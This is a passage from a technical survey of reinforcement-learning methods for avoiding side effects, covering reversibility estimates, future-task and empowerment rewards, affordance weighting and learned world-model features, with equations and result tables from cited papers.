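In *ICLR Rebuttals*, Rahaman and colleagues say that using data from non-random behaviour is perhaps the most important issue they left open. They suggest reweighting such data to resemble random behaviour. For example, if a careful resident walks into a vase on 5% of passes and a random agent would do so on 50%, each recorded collision would get a weight of 10 and each pass without one a weight of about 0.5. This could work where people have occasional accidents, but not for a kind of object that nobody has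 ever broken, because the data would contain no such accidents to reweight.

The reversal in the workshop also shows that the meaning of a rise in $h$ depends on whose behaviour produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues observe that learning $h$ from an expert amounts to inferring a reward from behaviour, because the expert's actions lead towards what the expert wants. In random data, $h$ rises towards what happens when nobody is in control. Data from an ordinary household mixes the two, because its members wash and dirty plates, and break and mend chairs. When $h$ rises in such data, the cause may be an achievement or an accident, and an agent needs other evidence to tell which.

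### Asking which state came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, compare states in pairs instead of giving each one a number. Their measure, precedence, is the probability that state $x$ comes before state $y$ when both occur in the same run:

$$\psi_\pi(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\#\{(t,t') : t < t',\ s_t = x,\ s_{t'} = y\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\#\{(t,t') : t \neq t',\ s_t = x,\ s_{t'} = y\}\big]}.$$

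The symbol # means "the number of", so the formula divides the number of pairs in which $x$ comes first by the number of all pairs. The reversibility score of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the average probability that its result, $s'$, comes before $s$:

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s', s)\big].$$

If the agent breaks a vase, the broken vase never comes before the intact one, so the score is 0. If it repeatedly opens and closes a door, the open door comes before the closed one about as often as after it, so the score is close to 1/2.

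For an intermediate case, suppose an action always leads from $s$ to $s'$, after which the agent either returns to $s$ with probability $q$ and repeats the action, or leaves both states for good. The score is then $q/(1+q)$, which is 0 if the agent never returns, 1/3 if it returns half the time, and 1/2 if it always returns. More generally, Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the probability of return, so a score near 0 means the agent will very probably not return.

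The agent can't count pairs in a world with too many states, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network instead. The network receives two observations from the same run, in shuffled order and no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and predicts which came first. The recording already contains the correct order, so nobody has to label anything.

An agent can use the resulting scores to apply a penalty or to filter its actions. The penalty applies whenever the agent takes an action that seems irreversible. The filter rejects any proposed action that scores below a threshold and makes the agent choose again. With the filter, the agent can avoid an irreversible action without first being penalised for it, if the record already covers similar actions.

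Grinsztajn and colleagues tested these agents on several tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the pole's fall is irreversible, so an agent can learn to keep the pole up without receiving the task's reward. A small grid called Turf is closer to the problem of side effects. The agent has to reach a goal. Stepping on grass permanently spoils it, but walking on a stone path does no harm. Taking reversibility into account reduced this damage to zero. The method also helped in Sokoban.

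These are good results for an agent that was told nothing about grass. But the only irreversible change in Turf is also the only change its designers counted as harm. Someone also has to choose the filter's threshold. A stricter threshold prevents more accidents but also rejects useful actions, including those that are slow to undo.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, make four criticisms of precedence:

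- The network learns only from the agent's own runs. An agent with fixed habits may never revisit a state it could easily return to, and the network will wrongly learn that leaving that state is irreversible.
- The fixed limit on the number of steps between observations hides slower forms of return.
- A single threshold has to serve for every state and action, however different they are.
- The agent has no means of undoing a damaging step once it has taken it.

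The first criticism is the most serious for anyone who hopes to learn from ordinary life, and the pottery workshop is an extreme case. In the repairer's record, the broken pot always comes before the whole one, so breaking a pot would get a score of 1 and the filter would allow it.

A few labels help considerably. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, a method that uses some yes-or-no labels of reversibility to train a classifier to recognise states the agent can't get out of. PAINT then uses the classifier to check the agent's current state. The paper reports that PAINT needed significantly fewer human interventions during training than methods that learn reversibility from the agent's experience alone. These labels contain much less information than a penalty for every change would, because they record only whether the agent was stuck.

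### Learning to put things back

An agent can also find out how hard a change is to undo by trying to undo it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train one policy to do a task and another, the reset policy, to return the world to its starting state afterwards. The reset policy also estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, how well it expects to do if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent may act only if

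$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability of getting back. With $Q_{\min} = 0.4$, the agent won't take a step that leaves it only a 30% chance of getting back, and the reset policy takes over instead.

Eysenbach and colleagues measured how often a person would have had to rescue the agent during training. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer. A simulated arm that pushes a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned much more reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

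This method is less likely than methods that learn from the order of events in random runs to rate a change as irreversible just because undoing it takes skill. A random agent that pulls books off a sorted shelf will almost never put them back in order, so $h$ and precedence would both rate the mess as nearly irreversible. A robot that has learned to sort books can correctly estimate that the mess would take a few minutes to fix. If the robot learned kintsugi, the craft of repairing broken pottery, it would count a broken pot as partly recoverable, but it would have no reason to prefer breaking pots.

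However, a designer still has to define by hand what counts as having returned, which is Armstrong's question about which states are close enough to the original. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote a separate reset reward for each task. For the puck, the reward depends mainly on its distance from its starting position, so an arm that broke a lamp and then put the puck back would still count as having reset the world.

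An agent that learns by practice may also have to break fragile things before it learns to avoid breaking them. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest specifying how bad each type of reset is, but that would be a human label.

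### Rollback

Sorstkins and colleagues give the agent an undo operation. Their method keeps an estimate $\Phi(s,a)$ of how often the agent gets back to state $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$. After each attempt, it moves the estimate a little towards 1 if the agent returned in time and towards 0 if it didn't. The agent's reward then becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda\big(1 - \Phi(s,a)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is again the strength of a penalty. If a step also turns out much worse than the agent expected, the program puts the agent back in its previous state. In both of the games they used, rewards are mostly negative, and the program undoes a step when its estimated outcome is at least three times as bad as the agent's earlier estimate.

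The researchers ran 100,000 episodes of each game. In Cliff Walking, the agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, the agent loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The researchers compared the full method with ordinary Q-learning, a standard way of learning the value of actions, and with versions of the method that used only some of its parts.

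| Agent | Falls per episode, Cliff Walking | Average reward, Cliff Walking | Illegal actions per episode, Taxi | Average reward, Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

The undo operation prevented nearly all the accidents. The penalty for irreversibility did slightly worse than no penalty, and combining it with the undo operation slightly reduced the reward in both games.

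Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to the many moves in these games that leave the state unchanged or send the agent back to the start. An illegal drop-off loses the agent 10 points but leaves the taxi and its passenger where they were, so there is nothing to reverse. After a fall, the agent can walk back along the same route. An agent that makes steady progress towards the goal has no reason to return to a square within two steps, so the penalty for irreversibility applies to its best moves. These two toy games show that reversibility can be unrelated to what a designer wants to penalize, though they can't show that it is a bad guide in general.

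The new estimate also shares some of the weaknesses its inventors find in precedence. It still depends on the agent's habits, and someone has to choose the time limit $K$. The best starting value for $\Phi$ was close to 0 in Cliff Walking and 0.8 to 0.9 in Taxi, so the designer has to know beforehand roughly how dangerous the world is.

Rollback itself does little to help with side effects. It requires a way to restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulation but, as Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge, may be hard in a real system. The program also rolls back a bad outcome only if the agent's reward reflects it, so it wouldn't undo breaking a vase if the designer forgot to penalise that.

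### What the cost of return measures

All of these methods estimate how hard it is to get back to an earlier state, whether for a random agent, for the agent that produced the record, or for one that has practised returning. This cost is related to harm, because it limits how much a mistake can cost. Suppose a change would cause a total loss of $V$ if it were permanent. Someone can instead reverse it at a cost of $R$, after it has already caused a loss of $m$. If people choose the cheaper course, the loss is

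$$\min(V,\; m + R).$$

A muddy footprint on a pale carpet might have a $V$ of 50, but if the effort of cleaning it counts for 2 and the annoyance until then counts for 1, the loss is only 3. An agent that knows nothing about people's values can therefore reasonably prefer changes with a low $R$. People also work hard to arrange things in ways that wouldn't arise by chance, so they would often regret changes that a random agent can make but not undo.

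But a change can be hard to undo without being harmful. When a robot wipes cookie crumbs off a table, nobody could put every crumb back where it lay, so $R$ is practically infinite. $V$ is zero or less, because the residents wanted the table clean. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible action can be good or bad, and many tasks, like making an omelette, require one.

A change can also matter when it is easy to undo. Suppose a robot moves a wheelchair from beside a bed into the hall at night to clean the floor, and the owner wakes up and can't get out of bed until somebody comes. The robot could bring the chair back in ten seconds, and chairs move in both directions in any record, so a penalty based on $h$, precedence or a learned reset policy would be close to zero.

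The owner cannot get the lost hour back, but an hour passes just as irreversibly when the chair stays by the bed. To count only the first hour as a loss, an agent has to know what the owner would have done with it. The ten seconds were also only the robot's time to return the chair, and the owner couldn't have fetched it at all.

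## Does losing the possible uses of things show which changes are costly?

The owner of the wheelchair lost an affordance while the chair stood in the hall. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined this word in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal or person, and researchers now use it mostly for the actions an object or situation makes possible. The same object can offer different things to different agents, as water offers swimming to a fish but not to a cat.

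An agent might learn from unlabelled evidence what people can do with the things around them, then penalise each change for the uses it removes. If $C_u(s)$ measures how well somebody can carry out use $u$ in state $s$, and $b$ is the baseline state, the penalty would be

$$\sum_u w_u \max\big(C_u(b) - C_u(s),\, 0\big).$$

A measure of lost uses has the same form as relative reachability, with uses in place of states, and it still contains a weight for every use. Its advantage is that uses are closer than states to what people care about. A robot that stirs the air in a room makes a huge number of states unreachable but removes hardly any uses.

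### When does an object afford an action?

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances for an agent in a Markov decision process. They start from an intent, $I_a(s)$, which is the result that action $a$ should have in state $s$, written as a probability distribution over next states. The state affords the action if the actual result is close enough to the intended one:

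$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no possible outcome. An agent that intends to move left in a grid, for example, can do so from every square except those beside the left wall.

Suppose switching on a kettle is intended to produce hot water every time. A kettle that works 95% of the time is at a distance of 0.05 from this intent, one that works 60% of the time is at 0.4, and a broken one is at 1. If the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the 60% kettle no longer affords boiling water, but if $\epsilon$ is 0.5, it still does. Somebody therefore has to choose $\epsilon$ before an agent can tell whether a use has been lost. Something also has to supply the intents, and Khetarpal and colleagues allow this to be a person, a planner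 or a learning process.

Their purpose was to speed up planning by ignoring actions that wouldn't work, not to limit side effects. In one of their examples, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who has an upset stomach or is about to go to bed. This makes affordances appealing, because an agent can learn what a coffee machine does without knowing whether anyone wants coffee. But it also means that a complete list of affordances doesn't show which of them anyone would miss.

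### Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible

The most developed version of the idea comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown next task:

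$$\beta\, D(s) \sum_i V_i(s)\, F(i), \qquad\text{where}\qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Task $i$ is to reach a goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from $s$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.90, and an unreachable one has a value of 0. $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then, because the method treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task stops at any step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count, and the researchers used the highest value at which the agent still did its current task.

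An agent that tries only to keep its starting state reachable is a special case, in which $F$ gives all the probability to one future task, returning to the start. Breaking an egg for an omelette makes that task impossible, and the agent has no other task to protect, so it loses nothing more by setting fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues instead made every state an equally likely goal, $F(i) = 1/|S|$, so the agent still has many other tasks to protect after breaking the egg.

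By itself, the reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere when a person is about to eat the sushi, since eating it would make every future task involving the sushi impossible. The researchers therefore add an inaction baseline. In a deterministic environment, each task then counts only for its value in the actual state or in the baseline state, whichever is smaller, and the agent has the same incentives as under relative reachability.

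They tested the method in the sushi restaurant, in a room with a vase, and in two kinds of box puzzle. In the Box test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side, where it can still be moved. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins, which then disappear, and can save time by pushing boxes to where nobody can retrieve them. The table shows the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the other environments) per episode.

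| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

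The exact method with a baseline avoided every side effect in the puzzles that fit in memory. The largest puzzle required the neural network, which prevented about two thirds of the damage there.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed their advice about baselines. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for opening the door whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. They therefore recommend the ordinary inaction baseline, although it led an earlier agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

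### The weights are in the task distribution

$F(i)$ multiplies the value of each future task, so it serves as the weights $w_i$. A uniform $F$ treats all future tasks as equally important, but even this is hard to achieve in practice. The neural network trained on ten goals at a time, drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had already encountered. An agent trained this way in a house would give most weight to the rooms it had visited most. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback, which would mean using human labels.

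Videos of everyday life are a possible source of $F$ without labels. *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues, 2023) uses videos filmed from the point of view of people handling objects. Off-the-shelf software finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object, marks the points of contact, and traces the hand's movement afterwards. The researchers pair the contact points and movement with an earlier frame that contains no hand, so the model learns to predict from a picture of an untouched scene where a person would take hold and which way the hand would move.

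In eight tasks, such as opening a cabinet or lifting a lid, real robots that learned from practice data collected with the model's help succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best method. Bahl and colleagues also used the model to help robots explore, by favouring the movements that changed the scene most. Knowing how people use things can therefore make an agent better at causing changes, as well as at recognising which uses those changes would remove.

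Newer systems have the same practical aim. *VLAff* (2026) describes a model that learns from similar videos where to touch an object, how to grasp it and how to move it. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) reports that adding human videos to a robot's training raised its success rate on household tasks from 63.7% to 69.4% if the training also taught the model where and how strongly people interact with things. Without that part, the same videos lowered the success rate from 57.3% to 55.1%. Neither system estimates how much anyone would mind losing a use, but a designer could count how often each use occurs in the videos and set

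$$\hat F(u) = \frac{n_u}{\sum_v n_v},$$

where $n_u$ is the number of times people carry out use $u$.

Such counts would be very uneven. In the unscripted kitchen footage of the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), the 90% of objects that people touch least account for 24% of the contacts between hands and objects. Objects in the most-touched tenth would therefore get, on average, nearly 30 times the weight of the rest.

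### A kettle, a key and a photograph

Suppose an agent has a list of 100 possible uses of things in a house, and a month of video in which people use things 1,000 times in total. The kettle supports four uses on the list. One key opens a shed full of tools and bicycles, which support 20. A family photograph supports one, looking at it. These numbers are invented.

| Loss | Uses removed, out of 100 | Occasions in the video, out of 1,000 | Penalty if all uses count equally | Penalty if uses count by frequency |
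|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | 4 | 180 | 4% | 18% |
| Lost shed key | 20 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Torn family photograph | 1 | 0 | 1% | 0% |

Losing the key is five times as bad as breaking the kettle with equal weights, but breaking the kettle is 30 times as bad as losing the key with weights based on frequency. Tearing the photograph ranks as the least bad either way, although the photograph may be the only one of the three that the family can't replace.

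Allowing for replacement helps a little. Suppose the agent can replace the kettle in 24 hours and the key in 48, and discounts the future by 1% an hour. The delay then removes 21% of the value of the kettle's uses and 38% of the value of the key's. With equal weights, the penalties become 0.9% for the kettle, 7.7% for the key and 1% for the photograph. The photograph's penalty is now slightly higher than the kettle's, but the agent would still tear the photograph to avoid losing a key for two days. With weights based on frequency, the photograph's penalty is still zero.

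Counting lost uses gives little protection to either the photograph or an old receipt. The photograph would be better protected if the future tasks were complete states of the house, as in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues. If each state describes the photograph only as whole or torn, tearing it rules out half of all states. But tearing the receipt, described the same way, would also rule out half, so counting states protects the receipt as much as the photograph.

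A use's importance also depends on how much each occasion matters, but video can supply only the number of uses. If a household uses its kettle 2,000 times a year, and each use is worth 0.5, the kettle is worth 1,000 a year. A fire extinguisher that is needed once in 20 years, and then prevents a loss of 100,000, is worth 5,000 a year. Weights based on frequency would nevertheless give the kettle 40,000 times as much weight as the extinguisher.

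Counting how often people touch things may even reverse some of the evidence that other methods rely on. RLSP learns that people care about a vase from the fact that they must have walked around it for years, but the vase would score close to zero in a count of touches. People handle some of their most valued things as little as possible, and they use a photograph mainly by looking at it.

### Whose possibilities count?

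The future-task reward depends on what the agent itself will be able to do. After moving the wheelchair, the robot still needs only ten seconds to put it beside the bed, so it loses almost none of this reward.

Another result about preserving options has the same limit. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing its task:

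$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. At the edge of a cliff, a safe agent can't choose the step that leads over it. If three of its four actions are safe there, its entropy is at most $\ln 3 = 1.10$, compared with $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in the open. The agent therefore tends to avoid places with few safe actions. At higher values of $\alpha$, it stayed farther from the edge and took longer to reach its goal. This also made it safer when random disturbances were stronger than in training.

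The agent keeps this margin without being told how wide it should be, but a designer still has to specify which states count as failures. The agent would stay away from the photograph only if the designer had listed a torn photograph as a failure.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for what others will be able to achieve. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an additional

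$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s'),$$

where each $V$ is a possible account of how well somebody else could do from that state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. They call $\alpha_2$ a caring coefficient.

In one experiment, which uses a version of this reward for agents that act at the same time, two agents each have to make a box in a locked factory that has only one key. An agent with $\alpha_2 = 0$ leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 and raise the other's by 90, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 and raises the other's by 8. An agent that preserved only its own options would have no reason to return the key, since keeping it still lets that agent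 open the factory.

Choosing whom to care about can itself create side effects. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 1 walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, and a third person has to take the longer route too.

The method also needs the probabilities $P(V)$, which describe what other people are trying to achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing, but don't settle on a way to obtain these probabilities. A method without labels has to find much the same information.

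### Helping people without knowing their goals

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) try to avoid the need for goals by having a helper maximise another agent's choice. They measure choice by the number of states the other agent can reach within $n$ steps, or by the entropy of where it will be after $n$ steps. In one test, a helper that looked far enough ahead learned to hold a door open by standing on a switch, and the other agent walked through to an apple.

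The helpers also did well in two larger games. In a foraging game, where two agents must cooperate to pick apples, the helper did about as well as one trained on the other agent's actual reward. In a game of tag, a team of helpers protected the other agent better than a team that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's amount of choice changes at every step, while the shared reward changed mainly when somebody was caught.

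In these larger games, however, the experiments used the entropy of the other agent's next action as a shortcut. This entropy is low for someone who knows exactly where they want to go, so a helper could raise it by making a person less decided. The wider measure can also go wrong. In another test, where the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. Looking further ahead prevented this, but people often want to be somewhere with few options, such as in bed.

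A related measure, empowerment, is the amount of influence a person's actions have over what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I\big(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t\big)\Big],$$

where $a_t^H$ is the person's action, $s^+$ is a later state, and $I$ measures how much knowing the action would help to predict that state. If a person is equally likely to press either of two buttons, and they open different doors, the person has one bit of influence. If both buttons open the same door, the person has none.

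The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated person in Overcooked, a cooking game, and compared it with random actions, an older empowerment method, and an assistant that tries to infer the person's reward.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
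| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, an agent that inferred the reward did worse than one that acted at random, so leaving out the goals can help when an agent infers them badly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied empowerment to a coding assistant, although its experiments cover only competitive programming.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves that high empowerment over a long horizon guarantees a certain average reward for the person. But the average weights all possible reward functions equally, as a uniform $F$ does. The guarantee doesn't cover any one person, who may care most about something with little influence on later events. The researchers raise a similar objection. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one.

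Researchers also ask whose empowerment an assistant should increase. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to grid worlds in which an assistant helps one user. They compared the bystander's influence with its influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27–96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. For example, an office assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms for its manager. Yang and colleagues point out that reachability can miss this loss, because the rooms still exist and somebody can still use them.

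A recent theoretical proposal deals with more than one person from the start. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define the power of person $h$ as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they had it, and $\zeta$, for which they suggest a value of 2, favours goals that the person can reach reliably. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. A person with 1,024 such goals loses only 0.0014 bits if one disappears, while a person with four loses 0.42. The rule for combining people also gives more weight to those with less power.

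This handles the wheelchair well because the agent models what the owner can do, not just what the robot can do, and the owner has few other ways to reach any goal outside the bed. But for a person with 1,024 goals, tearing the photograph is still a loss of only 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham require that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, so the weights depend on which goals are listed. If ten of the listed goals needed the photograph instead of one, the loss would be about ten times as large. They suggest deriving the list from the generic human goals that language models encode.

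## Do the features a world model learns coincide with what people value?

If an agent could learn which features of the world matter, designers would not have to list human goals. An agent with a world model compresses each observation into a short code that leaves out most of the detail. If the code kept the features people care about, a designer could penalise changes in the code and ignore everything else.

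A commenter on an essay about impact and world states by Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) expressed this hope, arguing that a useful agent gives no weight to the air it displaces but will represent humans prominently if they affect its goals, so its representation provides a measure of impact "for free". Whether this is right depends on how strongly a world model represents each feature, or the feature's salience.

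### What compression keeps

An autoencoder like the one that produces Deep RLSP's features learns to reconstruct each observation from its code, and a predictive world model also learns to predict the next observation. In both cases, training keeps a feature in the code only if keeping it reduces the error enough.

The simplest autoencoders use only linear functions, and they reconstruct data best when they keep the directions in which the data vary most, as principal component analysis does. Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, found a similar ordering by importance among the numbers in the codes of nonlinear autoencoders trained with their compression method. Importance here means how much a number helps reconstruct the data, not how much people value what it represents.

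Suppose a camera watches a living room, and each feature of the room has two possible values. Feature $i$ changes the brightness of $n_i$ pixels by $c_i$, and takes its rarer value in a share $p_i$ of the images. If the features vary independently and affect different pixels, including feature $i$ in the code reduces the average squared error by

$$v_i = n_i\, c_i^2\, p_i (1-p_i).$$

A code of $k$ numbers keeps the $k$ features with the largest $v_i$. A designer could then use the squared distance between the codes of the state $s_t$ and the baseline state $b_t$ as an impact penalty, $\lVert E(s_t) - E(b_t)\rVert^2$, where $E$ is the encoder. A change in a feature in the code adds $n_i c_i^2$ to the penalty, and any other change adds nothing. The numbers in this example are invented.

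| Change | Pixels affected | Change in brightness | Share of images | Error saved | Weight in a two-number code | Weight in a three-number code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television screen brightens | 1,500 | 0.6 | 50% | 135 | 540 | 540 |
| Sun comes out | 4,000 | 0.3 | 50% | 90 | 360 | 360 |
| Vase breaks | 40 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Computer's files vanish | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

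With two numbers, the penalty for breaking the vase is zero, and with three it is 1/54 of the penalty for brightening the television screen.

A variational autoencoder gives different weights, because its training pushes every number in the code towards the same bell curve. A rare change therefore moves the code further than a common one, if the code includes it. In the linear case, the code leaves out any feature whose $v_i$ is smaller than the noise variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel. The designer chooses this variance, so a technical setting determines how much the vase counts. With a variance of 1, the vase has a weight of 0 and the television about 4. With a variance of 0.01, the vase has a weight of about 48, twelve times the television's.

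### One learned goal in SafeLife

The main experiment with learned features, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), instead used an autoencoder's code as an auxiliary goal for AUP. AUP then penalized the agent for changing how well it could pursue that goal. This penalty can cover changes that the code doesn't record. If the code tracks the brightness of the television, for example, losing the remote control leaves the code unchanged but reduces the agent's ability to brighten the screen.

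They tested the method in SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. The agent walks around the grid, moves crates, and creates or destroys live cells beside it. These rules don't change cells next to the agent, so it can disturb a changing pattern just by approaching.

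Many levels contain fragile green patterns, which don't affect the agent's task reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), describe a version of the score that divides the damage by the number of green cells. In their example, the agent places a cell next to a stable structure and the structure collapses. Four of the seven green cells are lost, so the score is 4/7. They note that the score also rises when the agent causes new green cells to appear, and can then exceed 1. Whether it is right to count new cells as damage depends on what the cells represent.

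Turner and colleagues first had their agent act at random for 100,000 steps, and trained a variational autoencoder to compress the game screens it saw, shrunk and converted to greyscale, into a single number. They then used that number as a reward and trained a network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. Finally, they trained the agent on its task for 3.9 million steps without telling it that green cells mattered, and penalized actions that changed this estimate compared with doing nothing.

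The next table compares the result with that of an agent using the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Some of the training schedules differed slightly.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Create grey cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| append-spawn | The same, while other squares produce yellow cells at random | 39% | 111% |
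| append-still | The same as the first task, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are impressive results for a penalty based on a single number that nobody designed. In append-spawn, part of the improvement may come from the agent's runs being 67% as long. Shorter runs can't explain the result in append-still, where the agent took about 780 steps per run instead of 472 and still did less damage.

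But the best result, with 27.8% of the side effects left, probably overstates how well the method works. It comes from append-still-easy, the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings, and they tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. In a second set of experiments on this task, with other randomly generated levels, the method left 52% of the side effects. When every run took place on a new level, it left 78% and earned 19% less reward. A household robot would be closer to this last case, because it can't train in the house where it will work.

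### What the learned feature contributed

To test whether the autoencoder mattered, Turner and colleagues replaced its code with a random goal, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen. If any goal would work, this one should have protected the green cells equally well. The random goal did no better on side effects in append-still-easy than a different learning algorithm with no penalty, and in prune-still-easy it made no difference. In append-still, it did slightly worse than the learned goal.

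The random goal did much better in append-spawn. It prevented 48% of the side effects, compared with 61% for the learned goal, and earned as much reward. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the random goal's performance in this task as extremely poor.) The learned code therefore seems to have helped, but how much is uncertain. The paper lists a penalty strength of 0.001 for the random goal, while the strength for the learned goal rose to 0.1 during training. These strengths aren't directly comparable, because the two goals may have different scales.

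Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The penalty weights all cells equally and uses no learned features, yet it protected the green cells better than AUP did in prune-still-easy and append-still, where the agent caused nearly every change. However, this agent received less reward than AUP, partly because the penalty discouraged it from moving crates that it could have put back. In append-spawn, where new cells keep appearing regardless of what the agent does, it wandered and usually received no reward.

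AUP's advantage in append-spawn may come more from its inaction baseline than from its features, since cells that would have appeared anyway add little to the penalty. The random goal uses the same baseline, which would explain why it did well in append-spawn and badly in tasks where less changes on its own.

If a longer code captured more of what matters, it should have prevented more damage. Turner and colleagues varied the length of the code and the number of auxiliary goals in append-still-easy, with these results:

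| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
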